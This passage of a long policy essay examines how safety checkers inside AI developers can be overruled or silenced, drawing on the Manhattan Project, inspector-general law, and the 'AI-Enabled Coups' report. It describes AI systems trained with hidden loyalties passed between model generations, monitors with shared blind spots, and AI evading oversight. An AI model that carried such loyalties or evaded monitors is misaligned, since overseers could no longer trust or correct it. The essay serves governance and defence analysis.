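This second standard is demanding, and OpenAI would have to present the missing details in court to meet it. If OpenAI could prove that a researcher had sent model designs to an outsider, it would probably win even if some managers also disliked the researcher's views. If it could prove only that the researcher had discussed permitted subjects on the wrong app, its case would be much weaker, especially if it had let others do the same. A judge could examine the evidence under seal, so OpenAI would not have to publish its designs.

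### Secrecy and disclosure

OpenAI has good reasons to guard its designs. Knowing how Astra worked could save a rival a great deal of research, and a foreign government could use the information too. The Free Press Journal notes that police had recently arrested a man for allegedly bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms. A leak could also harm safety directly. Pachocki called The Information's report confused, but said he worried about starting a race between companies to build models that nobody can monitor.

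However, evaluators may need to know about the same designs. A model's architecture helps determine whether it writes down its reasoning, and therefore whether a monitor can read that reasoning. Even Anthropic withholds model architectures from METR, because it considers the risk of a leak high. An evaluator could find that monitoring had become less reliable and never learn that the company's choice of design had made this likely.

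Korbak and the other researchers have asked for a written rule, which could settle many of these cases in advance. Anthropic's rule is a reasonable start because it tells employees to share information with METR except in named categories, so they don't have to ask whether each conversation is allowed. OpenAI's protocols of November 16 set limits for the assessors, but employees also need to know which facts they can mention without risking their jobs.

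A more detailed rule could treat the effects of a design differently from the way it works. Suppose a new model writes down only a tenth as much of its reasoning as the last one, and the monitor catches half as many violations. An employee could freely tell an evaluator both figures. If the evaluator needed to know why, a few of its staff could study the design in a secure room on the company's premises. The rule could also require everyone to use a chat system that keeps a record and gives copies to the company and the evaluator. Employees would then have no need for Signal, and either side could later prove what was said.

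A company can change its own written rules. Lawmakers could provide stronger protection by extending whistleblower law to cover reports to evaluators. Bullock's doubts about this are reasonable if any private group could qualify by calling itself a safety organization. A narrower law could cover only evaluators that a state had licensed or the developer had admitted, and require them to keep trade secrets confidential and pass urgent warnings to a regulator. It would protect a researcher who told METR about a disabled monitor, but not one who sent the model's design to a friend at another laboratory.

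Protecting disclosures to evaluators would not stop a company from dismissing the same employee and giving another reason. OpenAI could give safety staff written reasons for a dismissal and have its Safety and Security Committee review the evidence before the dismissal takes effect. OpenAI could suspend the employee's access to secrets during the review so that it would not prolong a real leak. If the committee had reviewed the October cases, it could at least have told the rest of the staff whether talking to METR was among the reasons for the dismissals.

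## Dissent inside the Manhattan Project, a single secret developer

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for the US Army, is the nearest historical case of one organization secretly building a decisive technology. Its scientists could not do such work anywhere else in the country, and few people outside the project could understand their disputes because its existence was secret. By contrast, the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 can apply to other AI developers, and many people outside the company understand what they were arguing about. The comparison isn't exact, because the country was at war and the Manhattan Project's dissenters objected mainly to how the government would use the bomb, not to how carefully the project was building it.

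### What each worker could know

General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, relied on compartmentalization, letting each person know only what their job required. Workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors and needed Groves's permission to travel between sites, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Many learned what they had been making when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio.

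Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, was more open. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes how the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, started a weekly colloquium where staff discussed the work as a whole. Groves complained, and the two men agreed to admit scientists but not technicians. Groves still banned discussion of production schedules and engineering details at other sites, although Los Alamos needed this information.

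He had good reason to worry about leaks. Two Los Alamos scientists, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, were passing bomb designs to the Soviet Union. But compartmentalization made it hard for honest scientists to judge the project. A chemist could tell whether her process for extracting plutonium worked, but not whether Germany had a bomb program or whether anyone had decided to use the American one. In 1945, the physicist Leo Szilard had to infer that a test was near from the Army's sudden ban on telephone calls to Los Alamos from the project's other laboratories.

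Outsiders could not help because they knew even less. In *Documents from Restricted Data*, the historian Alex Wellerstein writes that the project's leaders feared Congress, which could cut their funding or force a public debate. In February 1945, Representative Albert Engel threatened to do both unless Secretary of War Henry Stimson told him what the money was for. Engel had heard that a barrel of the new material could keep Berlin burning for a year. Stimson told him nothing, and Engel eventually gave in.

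### Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, had joined because he feared that Germany would get the bomb first. When he learned late in 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their project, he asked to leave. He recalls in *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 article, that the laboratory's intelligence chief then produced a thick dossier of allegations that he planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb.

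Rotblat showed that the agents had invented conversations, and the chief conceded that the dossier was worthless. The chief still ordered him not to tell anyone why he was leaving. The cover story was that Rotblat was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. A box containing all his research notes and letters disappeared on the train to New York, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

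Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of Germany, but the order kept them from learning that he had quit over it. When he asked people why they had stayed, most mentioned scientific curiosity. Others thought the bomb would save American lives, and some feared for their careers.

In a comment on a blog post by Wellerstein, the historian Stan Norris says Groves tried to limit who heard the news about Germany, to keep the scientists working. If so, Groves controlled the one fact on which many of them had based their consent. The leaders of a secret AGI project could do the same with intelligence about a foreign rival.

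The story of Rotblat's departure may be too simple. *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports biographer Andrew Brown's view that Rotblat was really pushed out. Groves was quarreling with the British over French scientists on the project, and the British could simplify matters by removing non-British members from their team. Rotblat himself said that he had left out personal matters that were not unimportant. He may have wanted to leave at the same time as his superiors wanted him to.

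### The Franck Report

By 1945, the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago had finished most of its work, and its scientists had more time to think about the bomb's consequences. They held seminars despite Army orders to meet only in twos and threes. On June 11, a committee of seven led by James Franck sent the government a report arguing against a surprise attack on Japan.

Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued in *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* that secrecy could protect the American lead for only a few years, so lasting safety required an international agreement. They warned that a country that suddenly used the bomb would find it hard to persuade others that it wanted such weapons abolished, and they proposed demonstrating it first in a desert or on a barren island. Even if no agreement was possible, they saw a reason to wait, because using the bomb would start an arms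 race that the United States would do better to delay.

Arthur Compton, the laboratory's director, forwarded the report to Stimson. In *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb*, Byers (2002) concludes that Compton meant his covering memo to blunt the report's effect. She says he wrongly claimed that the report had ignored arguments for immediate use. He also assured Stimson that a panel of scientists would respond within days.

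The panel consisted of Compton, Oppenheimer and two other senior scientists on the project. Four days later, it told Stimson's advisory group, the Interim Committee, that "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use." It mentioned that other scientists disagreed, but the people who judged their objection were also running the work, like a chief executive who hears an appeal against his own decision.

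The report also came too late. On June 1, the Interim Committee had already recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible. Compton told his senior staff about the committee but apparently not about its recommendation, so Franck's group was arguing about a question the committee had settled ten days earlier.

When one of the Franck Report's authors asked to publish it in 1946, Army censors deleted several passages. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, found that some of these were purely political. One deleted sentence warned that other countries might see the United States as "a nascent Germany", though Wellerstein is not certain of that reading.

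### Szilard's petition

Szilard had drafted the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein urged President Franklin Roosevelt to take up atomic research, and he had served on Franck's committee. In early July 1945, he circulated a petition asking President Harry Truman not to use the bomb at that stage of the war. This first version received 59 signatures in Chicago, and he then softened it to attract more. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them.

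Decades after signing the Szilard petition, Gest went through the archives and found about 152 signatures on three versions of it, 67 of them from Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee (*The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*). The number was limited because few workers knew enough about the bomb to have an opinion, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). Military officials stopped the petition from circulating at Oak Ridge. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded the physicist Edward Teller not to pass it around.

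Groves was meanwhile looking for evidence against Szilard. On July 4, he asked Winston Churchill's science adviser, Lord Cherwell, what Szilard had told him when they met in 1943. In *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*, Dannen (1995) notes that if Szilard had mentioned secret information, Groves could have charged him under the Espionage Act. Cherwell replied that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness".

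Szilard's colleagues persuaded him to send the petition through official channels:

- On July 19, he gave it to Compton, who passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, one of Groves's deputies.
- On July 25, Nichols sent it to Groves and recommended forwarding it to Truman "with the proper comments".
- On August 1, Groves's office delivered it to Stimson's office, while Truman was at a conference in Germany.
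- Stimson's assistant put it in a secret file. Five days later, the United States bombed Hiroshima.

An Army captain, Gordon Arneson, later recorded why the scientists' complaint had not reached the president. He wrote that the proper authorities had already settled the question and that the scientists had had adequate opportunity to express their views through the scientific panel. The existence of an official channel was therefore one of the reasons for stopping the complaint.

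Nichols had also told Groves that the petition and related papers generally supported the plans to use the bomb, citing a poll of about 150 Chicago scientists. In the poll, 15 percent wanted the most effective military use, and 46 percent wanted "a military demonstration in Japan" followed by another chance for Japan to surrender. Nichols later added the two groups together and concluded that 61 percent favored using the bomb in a military setting. In 1960, a magazine instead added the 46 percent to those who wanted a demonstration in the United States, and concluded that 72 percent favored a demonstration first.

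The petition would probably not have changed Truman's mind. Gest thinks the project had too much momentum by then, and Szilard did not expect to affect events. Ralph Bard, the Navy's under secretary and a member of the Interim Committee, dissented, left his post on July 1 and took his case to Truman in person, but this didn't change the decision either. Still, the project's officials had no good reason to decide for the president that he did not need to hear from the people who had built the weapon.

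After the war, Szilard tried to publish the petition. Groves had it classified as secret, and an officer told Szilard that this was probably because readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project. The government released the petition in 1958. The archives contain lists that grade the signers as "Important" or "Not Important" and often give the dates their employment ended. Dannen plausibly infers that officials used these lists to retaliate, but the lists alone don't prove it.

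### Oppenheimer's clearance

Unlike Szilard, Oppenheimer worked from within. In 1943, Army security officials advised against clearing him because of his Communist associations. Groves overruled them and called him "absolutely essential to the project", according to The New York Review of Books.

In November 1946, as Groves prepared to hand over the project, he wrote to David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), that he had given security clearances to some people whose loyalty was doubtful because their skills were vital. He recommended that the AEC now consider removing them. Wellerstein thinks Groves did not mean Oppenheimer, but the letter came up at Oppenheimer's security hearing in 1954. The letter shows that being indispensable gives a scientist little protection once the project no longer needs him.

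After the war, Oppenheimer chaired the AEC's main scientific advisory committee, which in 1949 opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. In December 1953, the AEC suspended his security clearance. Nichols, by then its general manager, signed the letter of charges, which listed Oppenheimer's old Communist ties and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. In June 1954, the commissioners voted four to one not to restore the clearance.

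The Atomic Energy Commission's majority said it revoked Oppenheimer's clearance because of his character and associations, not his advice, and he had lied to security officers during the war. But any scientist who read the charges could see that they included giving unwelcome advice. The Department of Energy voided the decision in 2022 because the process had been flawed.

A scientist who loses his clearance loses his job and his access to the evidence. His colleagues are no longer allowed to discuss it with him, and he still can't tell the public what he knows. An AGI project could silence its safety chief by revoking her clearance, even if her contract protected her from dismissal.

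### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that members of an organization that is going wrong can leave, which he called exit, or stay and object, which he called voice. Managers are more likely to listen to a critic who might leave. But if leaving is too easy, the best critics may go without trying to change anything.

Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project but could not say why, so his exit put no pressure on anyone. Leo Szilard spoke out but had no rival project to join. In 2023, OpenAI's staff spoke out and threatened to leave with Sam Altman, which helped get him reinstated.

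Hirschman also observed that leaving an organization is less of an escape for someone who must still live with what it does. An engineer who resigns from a reckless AGI project remains exposed to its mistakes, so she has a reason to stay and argue. If that project were the only developer, she would lack most of what helps dissenters at today's laboratories.

| What helps a dissenter | Competing AI developers in 2026 | Manhattan Project | Sole AGI developer |
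| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Another employer | Several developers and outside evaluators | Other physics, but no other bomb project | None at the frontier |
| Rival systems as evidence | Other companies' models and incidents | None | None |
| Outside experts | Rivals' researchers and many former staff | Very few, and the secret kept them from helping | Mostly former staff, whose knowledge soon goes out of date |
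| A legal right to speak | Partial, under laws such as California's SB 53 | None outside the official channels | Partial at best, and narrower if the work is classified |

A secret project may leave few experts outside it, even early on. In a February 1942 letter that Wellerstein reproduces, Vannevar Bush, who then oversaw the government's atomic research, suggested that if a bomb came within reach, the government should recruit nearly every American physicist who knew the subject and keep them all "under thorough control". A sole AGI developer could also remove outside scrutiny just by hiring everyone good enough to check its claims.

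Staff would still have some power if they acted together. The Manhattan Project continued after Joseph Rotblat left, but an AGI project might have to stop if half of the people who monitor its models resigned. To organize a joint resignation, they would have to know that their colleagues shared their doubts, and compartmentalization makes that hard to find out.

### The route for intelligence staff

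US law gives intelligence employees and contractors a way to report secret wrongdoing without leaking it. Someone with an "urgent concern" takes it to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. If it is, it goes to the head of the agency, who has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects it, the employee may approach the committees directly after notifying the agency head and following instructions on secrecy.

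The hardest test of this route began on August 12, 2019, when an intelligence officer filed a complaint that President Donald Trump had pressed Ukraine's president in a phone call to investigate Trump's rival Joe Biden. Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's inspector general, found the complaint credible and sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence, on August 26. Maguire did not forward it to Congress. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had concluded that the complaint was not an "urgent concern" because the call was not an intelligence activity under the director's authority.

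On September 9, Atkinson told the committees that a complaint existed, without revealing its contents. The committees received it on September 25, about three weeks late, after a subpoena and heavy press coverage. The House impeached Trump in December, and the Senate acquitted him. Trump removed Atkinson the following April.

The complaint reached Congress largely because Atkinson could tell the committees that someone was holding it back. Szilard had no one who could do this for him. In 2022, Congress gave inspectors general sole authority to decide what counts as an urgent concern, which closed the loophole Maguire's lawyers had used.

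Even so, the law would not have helped Szilard, because it excludes differences of opinion about public policy. It could protect an engineer who reported that her project had falsified a safety test, but not one who thought the project should not train the model at all. This limit is reasonable, since the committees can't investigate every disagreement. An AGI project could have a separate rule for such disagreements, requiring that any petition signed by, say, 50 cleared employees reach the board or the president unopened within two days.

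The project would need a broader definition of an urgent concern that covers complaints about danger, because a reckless training run may not break any law. The project's auditor should also be able to send credible complaints outside the project the same day, without going through the project's leaders, because a three-week delay is too long if a run is already under way.

The auditor would also need access to every compartment. One engineer may know that a monitor is off, and another that the model has just received new tools, but neither fact may seem alarming alone. Compartments also make it hard to complain anonymously. If only five people can read a log, a complaint about it nearly identifies its author. The auditor could partly protect the author by examining several teams' logs at once, without saying which one prompted the inquiry.

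The employee would still have only one possible employer in her field. A body outside the project should therefore decide whether she keeps her clearance, and the project could promise several years' pay to anyone who leaves after filing a credible complaint. The promise of pay might attract a few weak complaints, but it would cost very little compared with a large training run.

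## When AI systems do most of the project's work

General Groves could silence individual scientists, but he could not have built the bomb without thousands of people willing to work on it. Many checks in earlier cases also worked because leaders needed other people. James Comey held up a surveillance program by refusing to sign a form, and OpenAI's staff helped get Sam Altman reinstated by threatening to leave. Anyone who receives an order can refuse it, carry it out slowly or tell someone. If AI systems do most of the work, a leader may no longer need the people who could do these things.

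### The argument of "AI-Enabled Coups"

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from Forethought, argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize control of a state. They are writing about systems far more capable than those that existed in 2025. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Leaders depend on other people's cooperation. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and some of them may refuse an order they think is wrong.
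2. AI systems will eventually outperform the best human experts at the work that matters for taking power, such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy.
3. A leader could have these systems trained to obey him or a few people around him.
4. He could also have them trained to hide this loyalty, so that other institutions adopt them without knowing whom they serve.
5. A few people could have the strongest systems to themselves, leaving everyone else too weak to resist.
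6. Those people could then take power without needing anyone's consent.

One of the report's examples of refusal is the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, when the US attorney general and his deputy left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Richard Nixon. The next official in line dismissed the prosecutor, but the resignations caused such an outcry that Nixon had to accept a new one. Officials who refuse an order often fail to stop it, but they alert the public that something is wrong, which an AI system that simply followed the order would not do.

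Open loyalty to a leader could come about innocently. In one scenario, a company trains an AI system to replace its senior engineers and follow any legal instruction. Some engineers also want ethical limits, but managers persuade the company that these would reduce productivity. The system will then obey a harmful order that no law forbids, including an order to build a hidden loyalty into the next model.

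Davidson and colleagues think it would be very difficult today to build a secret loyalty into a major AI system, because it takes a lot of technical work and somebody would probably notice. If AI systems did that work, a chief executive could order it without any other person knowing. Each generation of models could then pass the loyalty on to the next, eventually including models the military uses.

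Exclusive access could also come about gradually. Researchers currently use their company's best models because they need them for their jobs. Once AI systems do those jobs, the company might restrict its best models to a few executives on security grounds. An executive might also demand unmonitored access.

### Objections to the argument

The report doesn't show that any of this is close, and it notes that people disagree widely about when AI will surpass human experts. It also says that AI systems won't be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, because there will be pressure to make them follow the law. A system trained to refuse illegal orders might do so more reliably than an official who fears losing her job. Automation could strengthen this check, provided someone other than the leader decides what the system must refuse.

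A leader would also have trouble confirming that his AI workforce was loyal to him. This might deter a cautious leader, but probably not one who trusts his systems too much.

One objection is that power might spread instead of concentrating. Davidson and colleagues cite data showing that only four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, compared with more than twenty after that. They still expect the number of frontier developers to fall because of rising costs and faster progress at the leading project. The objection does not apply if a project is already the only frontier developer.

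### How much of the work AI already does

The best public figures on automation inside an AI developer come from Anthropic. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude "leads" work when it can complete most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

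Anthropic produced this measure itself, largely with Claude. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude studied how they were done, and a separate Claude model rated how automated each one was. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. METR had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey of how staff used its models, partly for its sample size and the framing of its questions.

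However, outside evidence also points to rapid automation. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR later spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though human researchers remained in control.

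About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Software checks each action before an agent takes it, and other software reads the transcripts afterward. Mint reports that this second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person. Business Today says the system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand. If both figures describe the same transcripts, there are 50 to 100 million a week, and about one in every one to two million reaches a person through this system. Employees also check some of the agents' work when they supervise it.

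Human attention is already scarce. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged as of May 2026, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the bottleneck. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that by August, agents directed by employees were working six times as many hours as the employees. The agents spent about 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input, and a manager who wants faster research will be tempted to eliminate that wait. Anthropic's junior technical hiring also fell from 27 percent to 9 percent, which could eventually leave fewer experienced people to review the work.

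Suppose engineers produce 500 code changes a week and ten reviewers can read 50 each, enough to cover them all. If AI raises output to 3,000 changes, the same reviewers can read only one in six. If the same mistake appears in 20 changes, a random sample of that size still has a 97 percent chance of including at least one of them. But if a single change gives a model a hidden loyalty, the chance that anyone reads it is only 17 percent.

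### Remedies inside the project

Davidson and colleagues recommend that several people review all the code used to develop a model. In the example above, even one reading of each change would take 60 reviewers instead of ten. Their other proposals for the inside of a project need fewer people:

- Different teams should write the rules for a model's behavior, turn those rules into training data and train the model. Separate human teams should keep control of these stages even after AI can do all the work.
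- Access limits and logs should apply to the most senior executives.
- The project should calculate a digital fingerprint of each finished model and store it in several safe places, so that people can later check whether anyone has altered the model.
- Employees and auditors should have AI research tools as powerful as those the leaders have.
- Projects that use more computing power should need approval from more people.

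Dividing the stages of training is probably the most useful of these, because a person confined to one stage would find it much harder to insert a hidden loyalty. But two people could still conspire to write and approve the code. The project also can't ban all training of models with hidden aims, since researchers need such models to test their audits. In an experiment the report cites, teams tried to find a hidden objective that researchers had given a model. The teams with access to the training data found it, but a team that could only query the model did not. An auditor who can only query a finished model may therefore miss a hidden objective.

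Davidson and colleagues also call for a strong, independent board and say that employees should keep their influence even after AI can replace them. That influence is hard to guarantee because leaders would have to keep depending on people they no longer need. Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many of the protections. They reply that some leaders would consider seizing power only if it looked easy, and that removing protections is harder to justify if they barely slow down the work. This seems right for opportunists, but it offers little reassurance about a leader who has already decided to seize power.

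### AI reviewers and shared mistakes

AI reviewers could read every change and every log. They also have no salary or promotion to lose, so they would lack one of the main reasons Boeing's reviewers had for keeping quiet. A project could use three AI reviewers and stop a training run if any of them objected.

How much the extra reviewers help depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer misses a certain kind of danger 20 percent of the time. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss it is

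0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8 percent.

Now suppose half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared cause, such as a blind spot in the model underlying all three. In 10 percent of cases, this cause makes all of them fail together. In the other 90 percent, each reviewer must miss the danger about 11.1 percent of the time to keep its overall rate at 20 percent. The chance that all three miss it is then

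0.10 + 0.90 × 0.111³ ≈ 0.101, or about 10 percent.

This is nearly 13 times the figure for independent reviewers, and adding more copies hardly helps:

| Number of reviewers | All miss the danger, if independent | All miss it, if half of misses are shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |
| 10 | Almost never | 10.0% |

The calculation assumes that the reviewers are equally good, see the same accurate evidence and fail independently except when the shared cause is present. The share of one half is only an illustration. Human reviewers also share blind spots, especially if they trained together or rely on the same test results.

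A different kind of reviewer helps much more than another copy. Replacing the third AI reviewer with a person who also misses 20 percent of dangers, but for unrelated reasons, lowers the chance that all three miss a danger to about 2.2 percent. Even a person who misses half of all dangers would lower it to 5.6 percent. More independent reviewers also cause more false alarms. If three independent reviewers each wrongly object to 5 percent of safe runs, together they will stop about 14 percent of them.

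These figures apply only if misses are accidental. If a chief executive has had the reviewers trained to ignore a hidden loyalty, every copy could miss it every time. Davidson and colleagues warn that a lone project's audits of itself would be unreliable because the AI systems doing them might be secretly loyal too. If several developers have similar capabilities, one company's models can monitor another's. A sole developer could use an older model whose fingerprint outsiders hold, or let an outside body train a separate reviewer, but either would probably be weaker than the model it had to judge.

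### Who controls the reviewers

Madison expected officials to restrain one another because each had personal ambitions. Copies of an AI model have no separate careers or reputations to defend, so assigning one copy to research and another to safety doesn't make them rivals. A developer could give the safety copy something like a motive by training it to look for faults, but whoever controls its training could change that motive. It seems safer to rely on human ambition by putting the AI reviewers under a head of audit whose reputation depends on catching failures.

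*The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance* (Sawaf, 2026) argues that oversight is not really oversight when the developer runs it on the same computing system as the model it judges. The paper compares this to a soccer team refereeing its own match. It proposes a separate system, outside the model, that can observe the model while it runs and whose decisions others can inspect. The referee comparison is fair if the chief executive can retrain the monitor or switch it off, but rejecting all internal oversight goes too far, since the Navy's oversight of its submarine program is also internal and has a good record.

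The six questions apply to an AI reviewer as well as to a person:

| Question | Reviewer controlled by the chief executive | Reviewer controlled by audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who appoints and removes it? | His staff train it and can replace it | Audit chooses it and must approve any change |
| Who pays for it? | He can reduce its computing power | The board guarantees its computing power |
| What may it see? | The records his staff provide | All logs, code and training data |
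| What may it decide? | Which actions to flag | Which actions must wait until a person in audit clears them |
| Whom does it report to? | Research managers | Audit and the board committee |
| What if leaders overrule it? | They can change its instructions quietly | They leave a record they cannot delete |

An AI reviewer depends more on computing power than a human safety team does, because with too little it can't read everything. In one week of July 2026, about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. The company cautions that this is an imperfect measure, since some safety research depends more on people's time. Even an AI reviewer that has enough computing power and is controlled by the auditors could be unreliable, because AI systems sometimes evade the oversight people design for them.

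### What a two-week review costs

If research at Anthropic now moves 1.9 times as fast as it did before October 2025, a two-week pause delays as much progress as a pause of nearly four weeks would have then. A forecast in *AI-Enabled Coups* gives a 40 percent chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone will produce as much progress as three years at recent rates. Progress would then be nine times as fast as it has been recently, so a two-week pause would delay about 18 weeks' worth of progress at recent rates.

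A leader with a close rival would find that hard to accept. But at the same speed, two weeks without a review would produce 18 weeks' worth of unchecked changes.

AI could also make the review itself faster. Suppose a review takes ten working days, eight for running tests and reading logs and two for people to discuss the results. If AI does the first part ten times as fast, the review takes 2.8 days, most of it discussion. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to become the bottlenecks in research generally. Leaders will then want to shorten the discussion too, although that is where a person can still refuse.

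A project could protect that discussion by reserving it for large training runs and leaving ordinary code changes to AI reviewers. As in the four-unit project, the software that allocates chips could enforce the rule. Here it would require approval from one person each in research, safety review and audit. A chief executive whose AI systems had done all the other work would still need these three people to cooperate, and any of them could refuse or warn the board. Changing the software could require a regulator's approval as well, so that the chief executive couldn't simply remove the rule.

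## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares nine cases on the six questions from the first section. The last column shows what happened when leaders wanted to go ahead, or wanted to bypass or remove the checkers.

| Case | Who appoints and removes the checkers? | Who pays them? | What may they see? | What may they decide? | Whom do they report to? | What if leaders overrule them? | Result under pressure |
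| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Homeland Security's civil rights office | The president appoints the head | Congress, through the department | Department records, but no subpoenas | What to advise | The department and Congress | The program continues | Lost most of its staff in 2025 |
| Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) regulators, 1961–1974 | The commissioners | The AEC | License applications, but promoters ran the research | What to recommend | The commissioners | The commissioners decide | Commissioners withheld their accident figures |
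| NASA safety staff before Columbia | Mostly space center managers | Largely the programs they checked | What the programs collected | What to advise | Mostly center managers | The program can waive its own rules | Said little or nothing before two fatal accidents |
| The Navy's SUBSAFE offices | The Navy | The Navy, separately from the program manager | Signed records, ships and shipyards | Whether certification goes ahead | The certifying official | Certification waits | No certified submarine lost |
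| Inspectors general of large departments | The president, with Senate consent to the appointment | Congress, through a separate account | Agency records, with few exceptions | What to investigate and recommend | The agency's head and Congress | Congress can step in | Ended some FBI abuses, but the president fired about 17 of them in one night |
| Boeing's reviewers on the 737 MAX | Boeing | Boeing | Designs and test data | Whether a design complies | Boeing's managers | The concern can end inside Boeing | Their doubts did not reach the regulator |
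| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or his delegate | OpenAI | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | What to recommend | The chief executive or his delegate | Leaders proceed | Unknown; tests continued despite other staff's warnings |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic admits METR | METR's funders | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see | What to conclude | The public, after narrow redactions | The work goes on | No known test yet |
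| Manhattan Project scientists | Project officials | The project | What their jobs required | Nothing about the bomb's use | Project officials | Officials file the objection | Their petition did not reach the president |

### Do units that advise lose to units that must sign?

The cases differ in whether safety objections could block a decision. The Atomic Energy Commission approved the Fermi reactor despite its expert committee's doubts, and NASA's administrator launched a shuttle in 2006 over two formal objections. Under SUBSAFE, which has the best record in the table, three offices must agree before a submarine is certified.

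Boeing is the main counterexample. Its reviewers had the authority to withhold approval, and several knew of parts of the problem with the MAX, but they did not withhold it. OpenAI's board had a stronger power, which it used in 2023 to dismiss Sam Altman. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, 95 percent of the staff then signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him. A power to refuse does little good if its holder is afraid to use it, or if using it would cause the organization to collapse.

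Some advisers have also gotten their way. The FBI stopped using exigent letters after they were exposed by an inspector general who had no power to ban them, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. But the FBI lost little by stopping, and OpenAI's leaders had other reasons for caution.

SUBSAFE's record may also reflect the navy's existing concern about flooding. A navy that gives three offices a veto already takes flooding seriously, and it might have lost few submarines with good advisers alone. The evidence therefore supports the weaker claim that a leader who is determined to proceed can ignore an adviser, but must at least pressure or replace someone who withholds a required signature.

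### Do money and careers matter more than the organization chart?

NASA's head of safety and the AEC's regulators both reported to the top of their agencies, but the development programs controlled much of the money for safety work. Boeing's reviewers had a legal duty to the FAA, but Boeing paid their salaries.

These organizations differed in too many other ways for the cases to isolate the effect of money. A two-year field experiment in Gujarat, India, comes much closer. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, studied the private auditors who measure pollution from industrial plants. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher.

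For some of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors reported more truthfully and falsely passed far fewer plants. Their more honest reports also led the plants to reduce their pollution.

The experiment changed several incentives at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from pay. Rechecking was fairly easy, because a second person could measure the same chimney. Nobody has an equally simple way to recheck whether an AI model is hiding something.

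METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but Anthropic chose it. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, experts consider Anthropic's and OpenAI's choice of their own reviewers a problem for the reviewers' independence. The Gujarat results make that concern more credible, since firms in the corrupted system there both chose and paid their auditors.

Some people object regardless of who pays them. John Helgerson was a career CIA officer when he wrote a severely critical report on the agency's interrogators, and both objectors to the 2006 shuttle launch worked for NASA. Conversely, FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own specialists even though Boeing didn't pay them.

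OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers can't yet count for or against the claim, because the reason for it is in dispute. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. Employees will probably judge that promise by how OpenAI treats the next person who makes such a mistake.

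Reporting structure matters more when the problem is that leaders are uninformed. Before both the Challenger launch and the attack on Hugging Face, leaders had not heard some warnings that others in their organizations knew about. A rule about who must pass warnings to whom might have helped, though independent salaries probably would not have.

### Does an inside check last only while an outside body defends it?

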